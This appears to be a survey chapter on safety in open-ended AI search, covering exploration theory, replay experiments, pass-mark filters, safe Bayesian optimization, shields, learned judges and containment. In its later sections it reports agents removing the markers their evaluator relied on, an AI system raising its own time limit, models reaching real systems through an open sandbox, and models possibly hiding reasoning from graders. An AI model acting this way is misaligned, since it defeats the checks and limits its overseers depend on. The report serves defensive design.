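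At each step, the agent picks an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, and it can be any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is lenient about traps, because an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by getting as much reward as is possible there.

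The proof also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, from some point on, the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. A weaker form of optimality, in which only the average shortfall has to vanish, leads to a slightly weaker conclusion.

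If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't reach any dangerous state has lost most of its abilities. They add that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

The proof works roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan, such as drinking from unlabelled bottles, n times and then gives it up for good.
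2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the next attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. Nothing the agent has seen can tell the two apart. In the imagined environment it would be missing the maximum reward, and by the No Heaven assumption it is earning less than that now. An agent that does well in every environment therefore can't give the plan up.
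4. So the agent tries every plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming back.
5. If each attempt has at least a probability p of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero. For p = 0.01, it is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The event could just as well be a flooded laboratory or an injured bystander, so the theorem matters for safety. However, its conditions are far from those of a real open-ended system. The theorem covers agents that seek reward, while an open-ended search may have no reward to maximize. It concerns an infinite future and gives no date for the event, so an experiment with 300 rounds might finish long before anything happens. It also assumes that the agent succeeds in every computable environment, which is an extreme requirement.

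An agent can stop exploring if it treats some possibilities as too unlikely to be worth testing. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability, may do this. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this step never comes. If the agent values each later step 10 per cent less than the one before, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the risky action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will give a reward is 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.456, so the agent stops trying the risky action, despite the small chance that it would give a higher reward.

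In the discussion under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the researchers, a reader similarly objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to test every possibility. The researcher answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This claim is looser than the theorem and may well be right, but the proof doesn't establish it. The researcher also pointed out that almost any behaviour is optimal for an agent with suitable prior beliefs. Telling designers to build an agent like AIXI therefore doesn't tell them how much exploration is safe.

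The post advises that an agent should not explore at all and should leave exploration to a person or another trusted party. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee on this principle. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes whatever action looks best given its current beliefs. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

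Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The proof does not make Mentee safe when it acts alone, because Mentee can still misjudge an unfamiliar situation. This approach would also severely restrict an open-ended search, because the agent explores only where its mentor is willing to go.

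Cohen and colleagues suggest "parenting" as a broader model. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. In effect, this makes it true for a few years that mistakes are reversible, as the assumption requires, while the child learns which risks to avoid.

### How repeatable evolution is

We can't tell from either argument how much two runs of the same system would differ. Biologists have measured this in living things. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. He thought the experiment impossible, but *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 laboratory studies that did it on a small scale, using 17 species in total.

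The most thoroughly studied experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell and living in identical flasks with little glucose. After more than 65,000 generations, all twelve were much fitter and had larger cells. Their mutations were often in the same genes but rarely identical. Most populations were about equally fit in the flasks where they had evolved, but their fitness differed considerably on other foods. If AI systems behave similarly, benchmark scores will be easier to predict than the methods that produce them, and reviewers should be most cautious about behaviour in conditions that the run didn't include.

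Only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. This happened after more than 31,000 generations, and the population's numbers then grew several-fold. Researchers went back to frozen samples from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so at least one earlier mutation must have made it easier to evolve. For thousands of generations, nobody could see that this population was closer to a major change than the other eleven.

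History doesn't always have such a lasting effect. When researchers moved bacteria from the twelve populations to a different sugar after 2,000 generations, the bacteria differed greatly in fitness at first but had largely converged after another 1,000. Blount and colleagues conclude that close relatives tend to evolve in similar ways, and that this tendency weakens the longer they have been apart. The selection pressure in a flask also stays the same throughout, which makes these experiments more like directed search. A search that rewards artifacts for being different would probably be less repeatable.

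### Forking a run

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a similar experiment for open-ended AI in 2020. The experimenter runs a search for a fixed time, copies its state, continues each copy with different random numbers and measures how far the copies diverge. They admitted that starting conditions may be too remote from the eventual products for anyone to predict much, but they thought many runs might share higher-level regularities. For example, if 18 of 20 copies invent much the same tools, a reviewer can expect those tools in the next run.

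Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to measure an evolutionary run's potential to reach a chosen outcome, such as solving a problem. The experimenter starts many copies from each of several points in the run and records the share that reach the outcome. If 2 of 50 copies from generation 300 succeed and 30 of 50 from generation 400 do, something important happened between those generations, and further copies can narrow down when. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend saving the whole population, because saving only a sample can bias the result.

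In a demonstration of the method, the potential for success did not always rise when fitness rose, so scores can mislead anyone who uses them to judge what a system is about to do. The same method could measure a run's potential for a harmful outcome, such as disabling a check, but detecting rare harms takes many copies of the run. If none of 20 copies produces a harmful outcome, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 copies with no harmful outcome.

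Some of the divergence may be foreseeable from the state in which the copies start. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, forked simulated worlds of moving, lifelike patterns from exact saved states. They measured how much the parts of a world differ in the way they change from one moment to the next. If a share p of the parts follows one law of change, the rest follow another, and the two laws differ by D, this variety is:

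2 × p × (1 − p) × D

This measure of variety is 0.5D when the two kinds are equally common and 0.18D when one makes up 90 per cent. Copies that started from more varied states diverged more than copies that started from comparable but less varied ones. The result also held in two other kinds of simulated world. It comes from runs that the researchers had optimized for a related measure of complexity, and they measured how different the patterns became, not whether any of them was dangerous.

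No published study appears to have forked an open-ended system built on language models partway through a run and compared the safety of the copies. The closest experiments compare runs that were separate from the beginning. *Habitats* (2026), which evolves the objectives of agents, reports three such runs and warns that they may not be exactly reproducible because the language model received no fixed random seed. *AgentGA* (2026), in which agents evolve programs, has the same limitation. It includes a diagram of two runs that differ slightly in their first steps and then diverge, but the diagram is not based on data. Sheth and colleagues make the plausible claim that small changes can cascade through an open-ended system and make it diverge rapidly, but they do not measure this either.

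*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) found too little variety when a language model repeatedly modified a program with no selection for quality. The experiment ran 30 independent chains for each of four prompts, all from the same starting program, and a further test compared seven models. Most chains visited far fewer distinct programs than their 300 steps allowed and kept returning to the same few. By the formal definition, a chain that does this forever is not open-ended. The amount of repetition varied substantially with the prompt and the model, so a reviewer shouldn't assume a result for one model holds for its successor.

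To fork a run, the experimenter needs the full state of the system, including its archive, memory, files and exact model version. Missing random seeds are not a serious obstacle, since the copies need different random choices anyway. Researchers can often rerun a conventional evolutionary program from the same seed and save more detail the second time. They usually can't do this with a language model accessed through an outside company's interface, so they have to save snapshots during the run.

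Running time is a bigger obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run took about two weeks, so continuing 20 copies from its midpoint would take about 20 weeks of total running time, though the copies could run side by side. Each copy is also a real run that needs the same containment as the original, and it provides no evidence about rounds after the last one it reaches.

### Speed, novelty and safety

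Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed (how fast the system produces artifacts), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm). They say that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, and that this follows from the core properties of open-ended exploration. They give no derivation, and the formal definition of open-endedness has no term for speed.

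Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in them. This is consistent with growth outpacing security work, but there is no slower-growing registry to compare it with. The number of skills also doesn't show how many are original.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Unfamiliar artifacts take longer to check. For example, a reviewer who has 360 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes for a routine design and 60 for a novel one could check 36 routine designs or 6 novel ones. If the system produces ten novel designs a day, somebody has to slow it down, make its designs less novel or let four through unchecked. The conflict comes from the reviewer's limited time, so a second reviewer or a faster way of checking would ease it.

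A likely counterexample to the strong version is a system that searches for mathematical proofs in a sandbox, runs each one through a proof checker and stores the valid ones. Doubling its computers doubles its speed, and a better model can make its proofs more original. Neither change lets the system affect anything outside the sandbox, so speed and originality improve while the third corner of the triangle does not change.

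Sheth and colleagues could reply that confining the system to mathematics had already sacrificed novelty for safety, and that a stored proof might still break a widely used cipher once somebody reads it. Both points are fair, and they suggest that there is a real trade-off between novelty and safety for a system that can affect the world and already uses all the available checking. Even there, better checks or tighter limits on what artifacts can affect could improve safety without slowing the search. Sheth and colleagues' practical advice requires only this weaker claim. They would accept freer exploration in art and games than in drug discovery, and they want designers to state their chosen balance before the run, because research projects otherwise tend to favour speed and novelty.

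## Limiting what the search may try

A designer can set the balance between novelty and safety before a run by building limits into the search. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, which may include better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress probably suffers badly. It is unclear where between these extremes a society, or a search, gets the most benefit for the least risk.

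The timing of a limit also matters. A rule about which artifacts to keep can stop a harmful one from having descendants, but only after the system has tried it. A rule about what to try applies earlier, so it has to rely on a prediction of whether an artifact will be harmful.

### Pass marks

When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer walls from their maze, novelty search rarely reached the goal, because a robot could always finish somewhere new on the empty plain. In 2010 they added a minimal criterion, a requirement that a candidate must meet before it can have offspring. For example, only robots that stayed inside the maze might compete on novelty. In two maze experiments, the new method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The constraint helped because it ruled out a huge number of behaviours that didn't lead to a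 solution.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), Brant and Stanley then built a search that selects by pass marks alone, evolving mazes and maze-solving robots together. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that a robot must solve at least one of the current mazes, and a maze stays only if at least one robot solves it. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and of routes through them, without a novelty score or an archive. The criterion guarantees that every maze in the population has a known solution, but a robot that damaged the walls on its way through would also pass, because the criterion tests only whether mazes are solved.

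A stricter pass mark can greatly reduce variety. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) measured this in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move around and try to plant themselves. If a creature's colours match the ground closely enough, it has offspring, and its body becomes part of the ground that later creatures can match. Otherwise the program removes it. Creatures do not compete, since every one that meets the criterion reproduces.

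Soros and colleagues tried three levels of strictness, plus a version in which every creature could reproduce regardless of what it did. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the population had filled by the end.

| Required match | Runs | Bins filled (average) | What happened |
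|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Creatures stayed close to the original colours |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Bodies became more complex in an orderly way |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Behaviour was the most diverse |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting, and evolution stagnated |

The runs without a criterion filled every bin, as the 75 per cent runs did, but their creatures moved aimlessly and crashed into walls until none of them tried to plant any more. If scored only by the number of bins filled, these runs would have ranked as highly as the best ones.

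The share of creatures that passed is also a poor guide to how strict a criterion is. That share roughly doubled during the runs with a criterion, because the creatures evolved to meet it. So a designer who sees most artifacts pass a safety test can't conclude that the test barely restricts the search, because the artifacts may have become more alike as they evolved to pass it.

Researchers have since applied pass marks to language models. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system that evolves language models alongside the tasks that test them. It makes new models by merging the weights of existing ones and adding noise. A judge model reads each new model's answers to three random tasks, and the system discards models that write gibberish. It also removes tasks that no current model can solve and puts their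 parent tasks back.

Dai and colleagues counted a benchmark question as covered if at least one model in a group answered it correctly. Groups of eight evolved models covered 10.19 per cent more than one larger model, on average over four model families. But the larger model had only one attempt at each question. Compared with an ordinary model that had eight attempts, the evolved groups were ahead by 2.04 per cent. Both figures are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the filters contributed.

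AC/DC's filters check quality, not safety. A model that wrote fluent instructions for making a poison would pass the gibberish test. The test can also miss gibberish. If a model writes gibberish on one task in five, and one bad answer is enough to fail it, it still has about a 51 per cent chance of passing a test of three tasks (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The rule about impossible tasks also discards any task that only a later generation of models could have solved.

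Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints to minimal criterion coevolution, though they have not tested this. Such a constraint would make some safe artifacts harder to find, because an unsafe artifact can be a step towards a safe one. A toxic molecule may be one change away from a useful drug, and a search that is not allowed to build on that molecule has to find another route or miss the drug.

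### Forbidden categories

MAP-Elites and other quality-diversity methods sort artifacts into categories, so a designer can declare some categories off limits. A chemist who sorts molecules by toxicity, for example, could tell the program to leave the most toxic categories empty. But MAP-Elites has to test an artifact to find out which category it belongs in, so the program may still make and test many toxic molecules, even if it keeps none of them.

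Ecoffet and colleagues therefore set a harder problem, which they call selective discovery. The search has to find good artifacts without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, such as a robot controller that wrecks the robot. For a benchmark, they suggest adapting a 2015 system that evolved images and used an image classifier to score how well each one fitted many categories. The experimenter lists wanted and forbidden categories, and the search must reach a high score in every wanted category without ever producing a high-scoring image in a forbidden one. It controls only which stored images become parents, but it may be able to use relationships between categories. If rifles were forbidden, for example, it could avoid breeding from pictures of other long, thin objects.

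Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler benchmark for novelty search, where the goal is to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. They proposed both benchmarks but ran neither. Running them would show how many extra tests it takes to avoid the forbidden artifacts, and how confident a designer can be of avoiding them.

Never producing a forbidden offspring is a demanding standard for a search. Even if choosing parents carefully reduces the share of forbidden offspring to one in 1,000, the chance of producing 10,000 offspring with none forbidden is only about 0.005 per cent. To do much better, the search has to predict whether an offspring is forbidden before testing it, and such predictions are least reliable for the unfamiliar artifacts that an open-ended search is meant to find.

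A designer also has to decide what counts as evaluating something. A robot that crashes in a simulator hurts nobody, so the search can learn about crashes there, but a description of a new nerve agent may be dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody makes the substance.

### Expanding from known safe points

When numbers describe an artifact, as with the settings of a robot's controller, a search can start from settings known to be safe and work outwards. Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm for this, SafeOpt, in 2015. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), its assumptions include at least one known safe setting and a known Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the safety score can change per unit of distance between settings.

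Write l(z) for a cautious estimate of the safety score at a known safe setting z, L for the Lipschitz constant and h for the required score. The search may try a new setting a if, for some such z:

l(z) − L × distance(z, a) ≥ h

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses this rule in a version that handles several safety limits at once. The search works as follows:

1. It tests a safe setting and updates a statistical model, which gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting.
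2. It applies the rule and adds every setting that passes to the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that might perform best and for settings that might enlarge the set if it tested them. It tests whichever of these it is least certain about.
4. It stops when it can find no new safe settings, or when no further improvement is possible, according to the account in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

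Suppose a setting has a safety score of 0.9, the required score is 0.5, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The safe radius around that setting is:

(0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2

A setting 0.15 away must score at least 0.6, so the search may try it. A setting 0.25 away could score as little as 0.4, so the search skips it, even if its true score is 0.95. Measurement error shrinks the radius. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) subtracts the largest possible error before it applies the rule. With an error of up to 0.1, the radius in the example falls to 0.15.

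If the assumptions hold, the search is very unlikely to test an unsafe setting. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* also proves that the safe set grows after a limited number of tests, unless it cannot grow any further. But the set may stop growing long before it contains the best setting.

Imagine that the settings lie along a line. The true safety score is 0.9 at position 0 and falls steadily to 0.3 at position 0.6. It then rises again at the same rate and is back to 0.9 at position 1.2, where the best design happens to be. Everything between 0.4 and 0.8 scores below 0.5 and is therefore unsafe. The search starts at 0 and always tests the furthest setting it may try:

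| Position tested | Score found | Safe radius | Furthest safe position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.375 |

Each test halves the remaining distance to 0.4, so the search never gets past 0.4 or finds the design at 1.2. The score actually changes by only 1 per unit, so setting L to 1 would let the search reach the edge in one step, but it still couldn't cross. As long as L is at least as large as the true rate of change, every setting within a safe radius is safe, so the radius cannot extend across even a narrow unsafe gap.

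With two or more settings to vary, the search may find a way round the gap. The designer can also supply a known safe setting on the far side. Otherwise the search can only find the best value within the region it can safely reach from its starting point, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines as the safe optimum. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) likewise guarantees only the best setting within a subset.

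### Where the bound comes from

In practice, people seldom know how fast a safety score can change. If the true limit in the example were 4 and the designer assumed 2, a setting 0.2 away could score as little as 0.1, below the required 0.5. If the designer cautiously assumed 8, the radius would shrink to 0.05.

Even a correct bound can be too cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), which uses a related measure of smoothness, points out that the sharpest changes tend to be in unsafe areas, where the search will never go. A bound that covers those areas slows the search everywhere else, so the paper's method also estimates separate bounds for small regions.

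Other versions do without a Lipschitz constant. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone and treated a setting as safe if the statistical model predicted this with enough confidence. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) relies on its model in a similar way. But the designer of such a model must still assume how similar nearby settings are to a measured one, and if that assumption is wrong, the search can test something unsafe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models* adds that one earlier method avoided the Lipschitz constant only by giving up guarantees about exploration.

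A search can cross a gap between safe regions if the designer accepts some risk. The method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) can work in several separate safe regions, and guarantees a chosen probability of safety at each step. Its formula requires a designer who wants a 90 per cent probability to judge each setting by a value 1.28 standard deviations below the model's estimate. Using a value above the estimate would let the search try more settings, but guarantees less than a 50 per cent chance of safety. The risk also grows with the number of tests. If each test independently has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that 100 tests are all safe is about 0.6 per cent.

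*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticizes SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. This wastes tests when an engineer wants one good controller. It is less of a drawback for an open-ended search, because a design that performs worse now may still be useful as a stepping stone.

### Distances between programs and ideas

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a distance that limits how much safety can change. Such a distance is easy to find for the position of a valve but hard to find for a program. Suppose the distance between two programs of 1,000 characters is the share of characters that differ. One program empties a temporary folder and has a safety score of 0.9. Changing a single character makes it empty the whole disk, which scores 0. The distance is 0.001, so L must be at least 900, and the safe radius is at most 0.4 / 900,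 or about 0.0004. This is less than half a character, so the search is not allowed to make any edit.

The designer could compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. Two programs that sort a list by different methods would then correctly count as close. But the designer would have to run a program to observe what it does, and the designer needed the distance to decide whether running it is safe.

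A third option is to have a neural network turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. AC/DC uses embeddings to find the three stored tasks most similar to a new one. Embeddings work well enough for spotting near-copies, but texts with similar embeddings can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Advice on storing a chemical safely, for example, is likely to have an embedding close to that of instructions for making it explode.

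Sheth and colleagues propose keeping an open-ended search within a small neighbourhood of known safe behaviour. They recognize that this neighbourhood is easier to specify in simple domains, and suggest that in complex ones a language model could estimate how novel and risky an artifact is. Relying on a language model may be the only practical choice for programs and ideas, but it replaces a mathematical bound with a judgement that may be wrong.

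### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that could cause harm. Sheth and colleagues include shielding among the techniques that open-ended systems could adopt. Unlike SafeOpt, a shield doesn't need to restrict the agent to small steps. The agent can take an action very different from any it has tried before, as long as the shield's model of the world predicts that the action is harmless.

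The shield has to block any action that leads to a state from which the agent can't avoid harm, even if the harm would come later. Suppose a cart travels at three metres per second and needs five metres to stop. A shield that checks only the next second would let the cart get within four metres of a wall, which is too close to stop in time. Reachability analysis is a way to calculate which states make harm unavoidable.

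If the model is accurate and someone has listed every state to avoid, an agent that starts in a safe state will never enter a listed one. Both conditions are easier to meet for a cart on a known track than for a system that invents new kinds of artifact. Where the model is uncertain, the designer has to choose between blocking unfamiliar actions, which restricts discovery, and allowing them, which gives up the guarantee.

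### Penalties for side effects

People can't list every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried to penalize lasting changes of any kind. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing the states that an agent can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. In simplified form, the penalty is:

penalty = weight × (share of states that the agent has put out of reach)

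Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The shortest path knocks over a vase and earns a reward of 1, while a detour earns 0.9. If breaking the vase puts four of the room's ten possible states out of reach, and the weight is 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The shortcut is then worth 0.2, so the robot takes the detour even without a specific rule about vases.

But a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. If the robot also received a novelty reward of 1 for seeing the vase break, the shortcut would be worth 1.2 and the robot would break the vase. A designer who adds a side-effect penalty to a curious agent has to know how large the novelty reward can get.

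A high weight also penalizes useful work, which often makes permanent changes. A chemist who mixes two compounds usually can't separate them again, and a builder can't turn concrete back into cement. A penalty high enough to prevent every disaster might stop the agent from doing chemistry. Because the measure tracks how much the agent changes, regardless of whether the change is bad, it may penalize a new vaccine as heavily as a new poison. It also misses changes to anything the model leaves out. If the model doesn't include who knows a password, the agent can publish the password without any penalty.

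### Written principles and learned judges

A designer can also write principles in ordinary language and have a language model decide whether each proposed artifact complies with them. In 2022 Anthropic used a list of principles, which it called a constitution, to train a language model to be less harmful. Sheth and colleagues suggest applying such principles to open-ended systems, because a principle like "do not help anyone make a weapon" still makes sense when the system produces something new. They cite 2025 research suggesting that language models can judge compliance effectively if they first reason at enough length.

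This approach doesn't need a distance or a list of dangerous states, and the judge can read a program before anyone runs it. But it offers no guarantee. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that rules cannot cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. The judge may also misread an artifact that the rules do cover, particularly if the artifact is long or unlike anything in the judge's training data.

A search can exploit such mistakes without any intention to deceive. If the judge rejects 99 per cent of harmful programs and the search proposes 10,000 of them, about 100 get through. Some may pass because a comment describes the code as a harmless test. When these programs become parents, their offspring may inherit the comment. If half of the harmful offspring keep it and pass for the same reason, the judge's error rate on harmful offspring is at least 50 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent the designer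 measured.

Misleading comments caused a similar problem in ACES, the puzzle generator. A designer can hide comments from a safety judge too, but the code's names or structure may also be misleading.

If artifacts earn more reward the safer they look to the judge, the search will tend to keep improving how safe they look. A pass mark gives no credit beyond the minimum, so it should put less pressure on the judge's weak points. The designer can also have a second, different judge, which plays no part in the search, check a sample of accepted artifacts. If the two judges disagree more and more during the run, the search has probably found a weakness in one of them. This check won't detect a weakness that both judges share.

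Judges also reject harmless artifacts, and may make this mistake most often with the most original ones. Suppose a judge rejects 10 of 1,000 harmless routine designs but 200 of 1,000 harmless unusual ones, because it can't tell how the principles apply to the unusual designs. An overall rejection rate would hide this difference, so a reviewer should compare the rates for routine and unusual artifacts.

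### Measuring what limits cost

Few experiments have tested how safety limits affect diversity. SafeOpt algorithms, including the 2025 and 2026 versions, look for the best setting they can safely reach, so their results are little evidence of how many different good settings they could find. In 2026, Dai and colleagues measured the breadth of their models' abilities, but they did not design their filters to prevent harm.

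*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) measured both safety and diversity in a search for many different ways for a robot to walk. The method keeps the robot inside a circular safe area, using a recovery procedure to bring it back when it leaves. Over ten runs, the robot never needed a safety reset and only rarely took a single step outside. The search lost no coverage (the range of walking behaviours it found) and gained some because of how it chose which behaviours to try first.

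The type of limit probably contributed to the good result. The circle restricts where the robot may be, but it doesn't forbid any way of walking. A robot near the eastern edge can practise walking west and try walking east later. The robot could also recover from a step outside the circle, which would have been impossible if the edge had been a cliff. A limit on dangerous chemicals, by contrast, would permanently exclude some of the artifacts themselves.

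The variety a limit leaves also depends on how good it requires behaviour to be. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) examined this on a four-by-four grid, where an agent had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In this work, "safe" means performing no worse than an existing strategy. Many strategies of similar quality behaved very differently, but both the number of strategies and the differences among them shrank as quality approached the best possible. A rule that accepts only near-perfect behaviour therefore leaves a search much less to explore than one that accepts anything reasonably good. The example is tiny, but the pattern agrees with the results from Chromaria.

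Researchers could adapt Chromaria's design to test limits on language-model agents. They would run the same system in a simulated environment with a strict, moderate or lenient safety limit, or with none, and repeat each version several times. They would record every harmful action the agents attempted, including those the limit blocked, and measure the variety of useful artifacts with a metric the search itself does not use. The runs without a limit would be essential because, in Chromaria, removing the constraint was worse for open-endedness than keeping a lenient one.

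## Containing and supervising a run

A limit on what a search may try depends on an estimate of what is harmful, and that estimate can be wrong. A team therefore also needs a boundary that holds regardless of what the system produces, and a way to monitor what happens inside it. Most of these measures come from ordinary software security, but they are harder to maintain in open-ended runs because the system keeps changing.

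### Isolating the run and capping its costs

The team begins by using a sandbox to run everything the system writes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked and edited their own code in isolated environments, with a time limit on each execution. The first AI Scientist had little built-in isolation, and its designers advised users to run it in a container, limit its storage and block internet access except to a database of papers.

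Isolation protects outside computers without anyone having to predict what the system will do, but only if the sandbox is closed. In 2026, Claude models reached real systems through a test environment that somebody had left open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that run cybersecurity tests on its less restricted models to check that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

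Prompts should state a boundary as an instruction ("you should not access the internet"), not as a fact ("you do not have internet access"). The models in the incidents had been told that they did not have internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. Testers should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for another way to complete an impossible task.

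That last precaution matters even more for a problem-seeking system, which may keep writing impossible tasks. The filters in POET and AC/DC remove such tasks only after agents have tried them, so they offer no protection during those attempts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of containment: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company now thinks it can train its most advanced models responsibly only if they have no live internet access. A system like Dr. Zero, which uses a search engine to answer questions, would then need a stored copy of the web. That copy goes out of date and is one more service the team has to secure.

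Caps on time, computing and spending protect against runaway processes and waste. The AI Scientist once raised its own time limit, so the cap must be set outside any code the system can edit. In another run, it saved its progress at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The run as a whole also needs a cap. If each experiment may cost up to £5 and one experiment launches 1,000 others, the bill can reach £5,000 without any experiment exceeding its limit.

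Sheth and colleagues propose a further budget for complexity, which would limit how much each artifact may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up. But a limit on each step does not limit the total change. If every program may be 20 per cent longer than its parent, the twentieth generation can be 38 times as long as the original.

Tight caps can also end a search before it finds anything. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful new way to pack items into bins. Caps on computing don't measure harm either, since a single short command can do more damage than a week of wasted processor time.

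### Protecting the evaluator, the logs and the lineage

Next, the team puts the evaluator where the system can't edit it. This is meant to prevent what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, when an agent removed the markers its check relied on. Gong, Bi and colleagues call such rules "modification boundaries" in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026). For example, a coding agent may propose new skills but may not change the security tests or expand its own permissions.

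Logs need the same protection. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage, where nobody can alter a saved record. The company also wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a grader punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to omit that reasoning without changing its behaviour.

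This separation can fail by accident. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to use the chain of thought. Even when the separation holds, the evaluator can be wrong.

For each artifact, the team should record its parents, the versions of the model and evaluator, the test results, any change in permissions, and who or what approved it. If a fault is found later, the team can use this record to trace which other artifacts may be affected. For example, if a bad skill went into three workflows, and each workflow produced training data for two models, the team has to check three workflows and six models.

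IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI wants its training systems to identify everywhere a misaligned model's output was used, such as to generate data or grade other models. But a record of these uses shows only how a fault could have spread. Two agents may share a fault because both read the same misleading document rather than because one inherited it from the other. Notes that a system has repeatedly summarized may also no longer show their sources.

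### Stopping a run

Stopping rules work best if the team writes them before the run, when nobody has a promising result to protect. A rule might halt the search if an agent contacts an outside system, if refusals of harmful requests fall below a set level, or if unreviewed artifacts pile up. The team also has to specify what happens when nobody answers an alert.

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Guidelines the company published in September also call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

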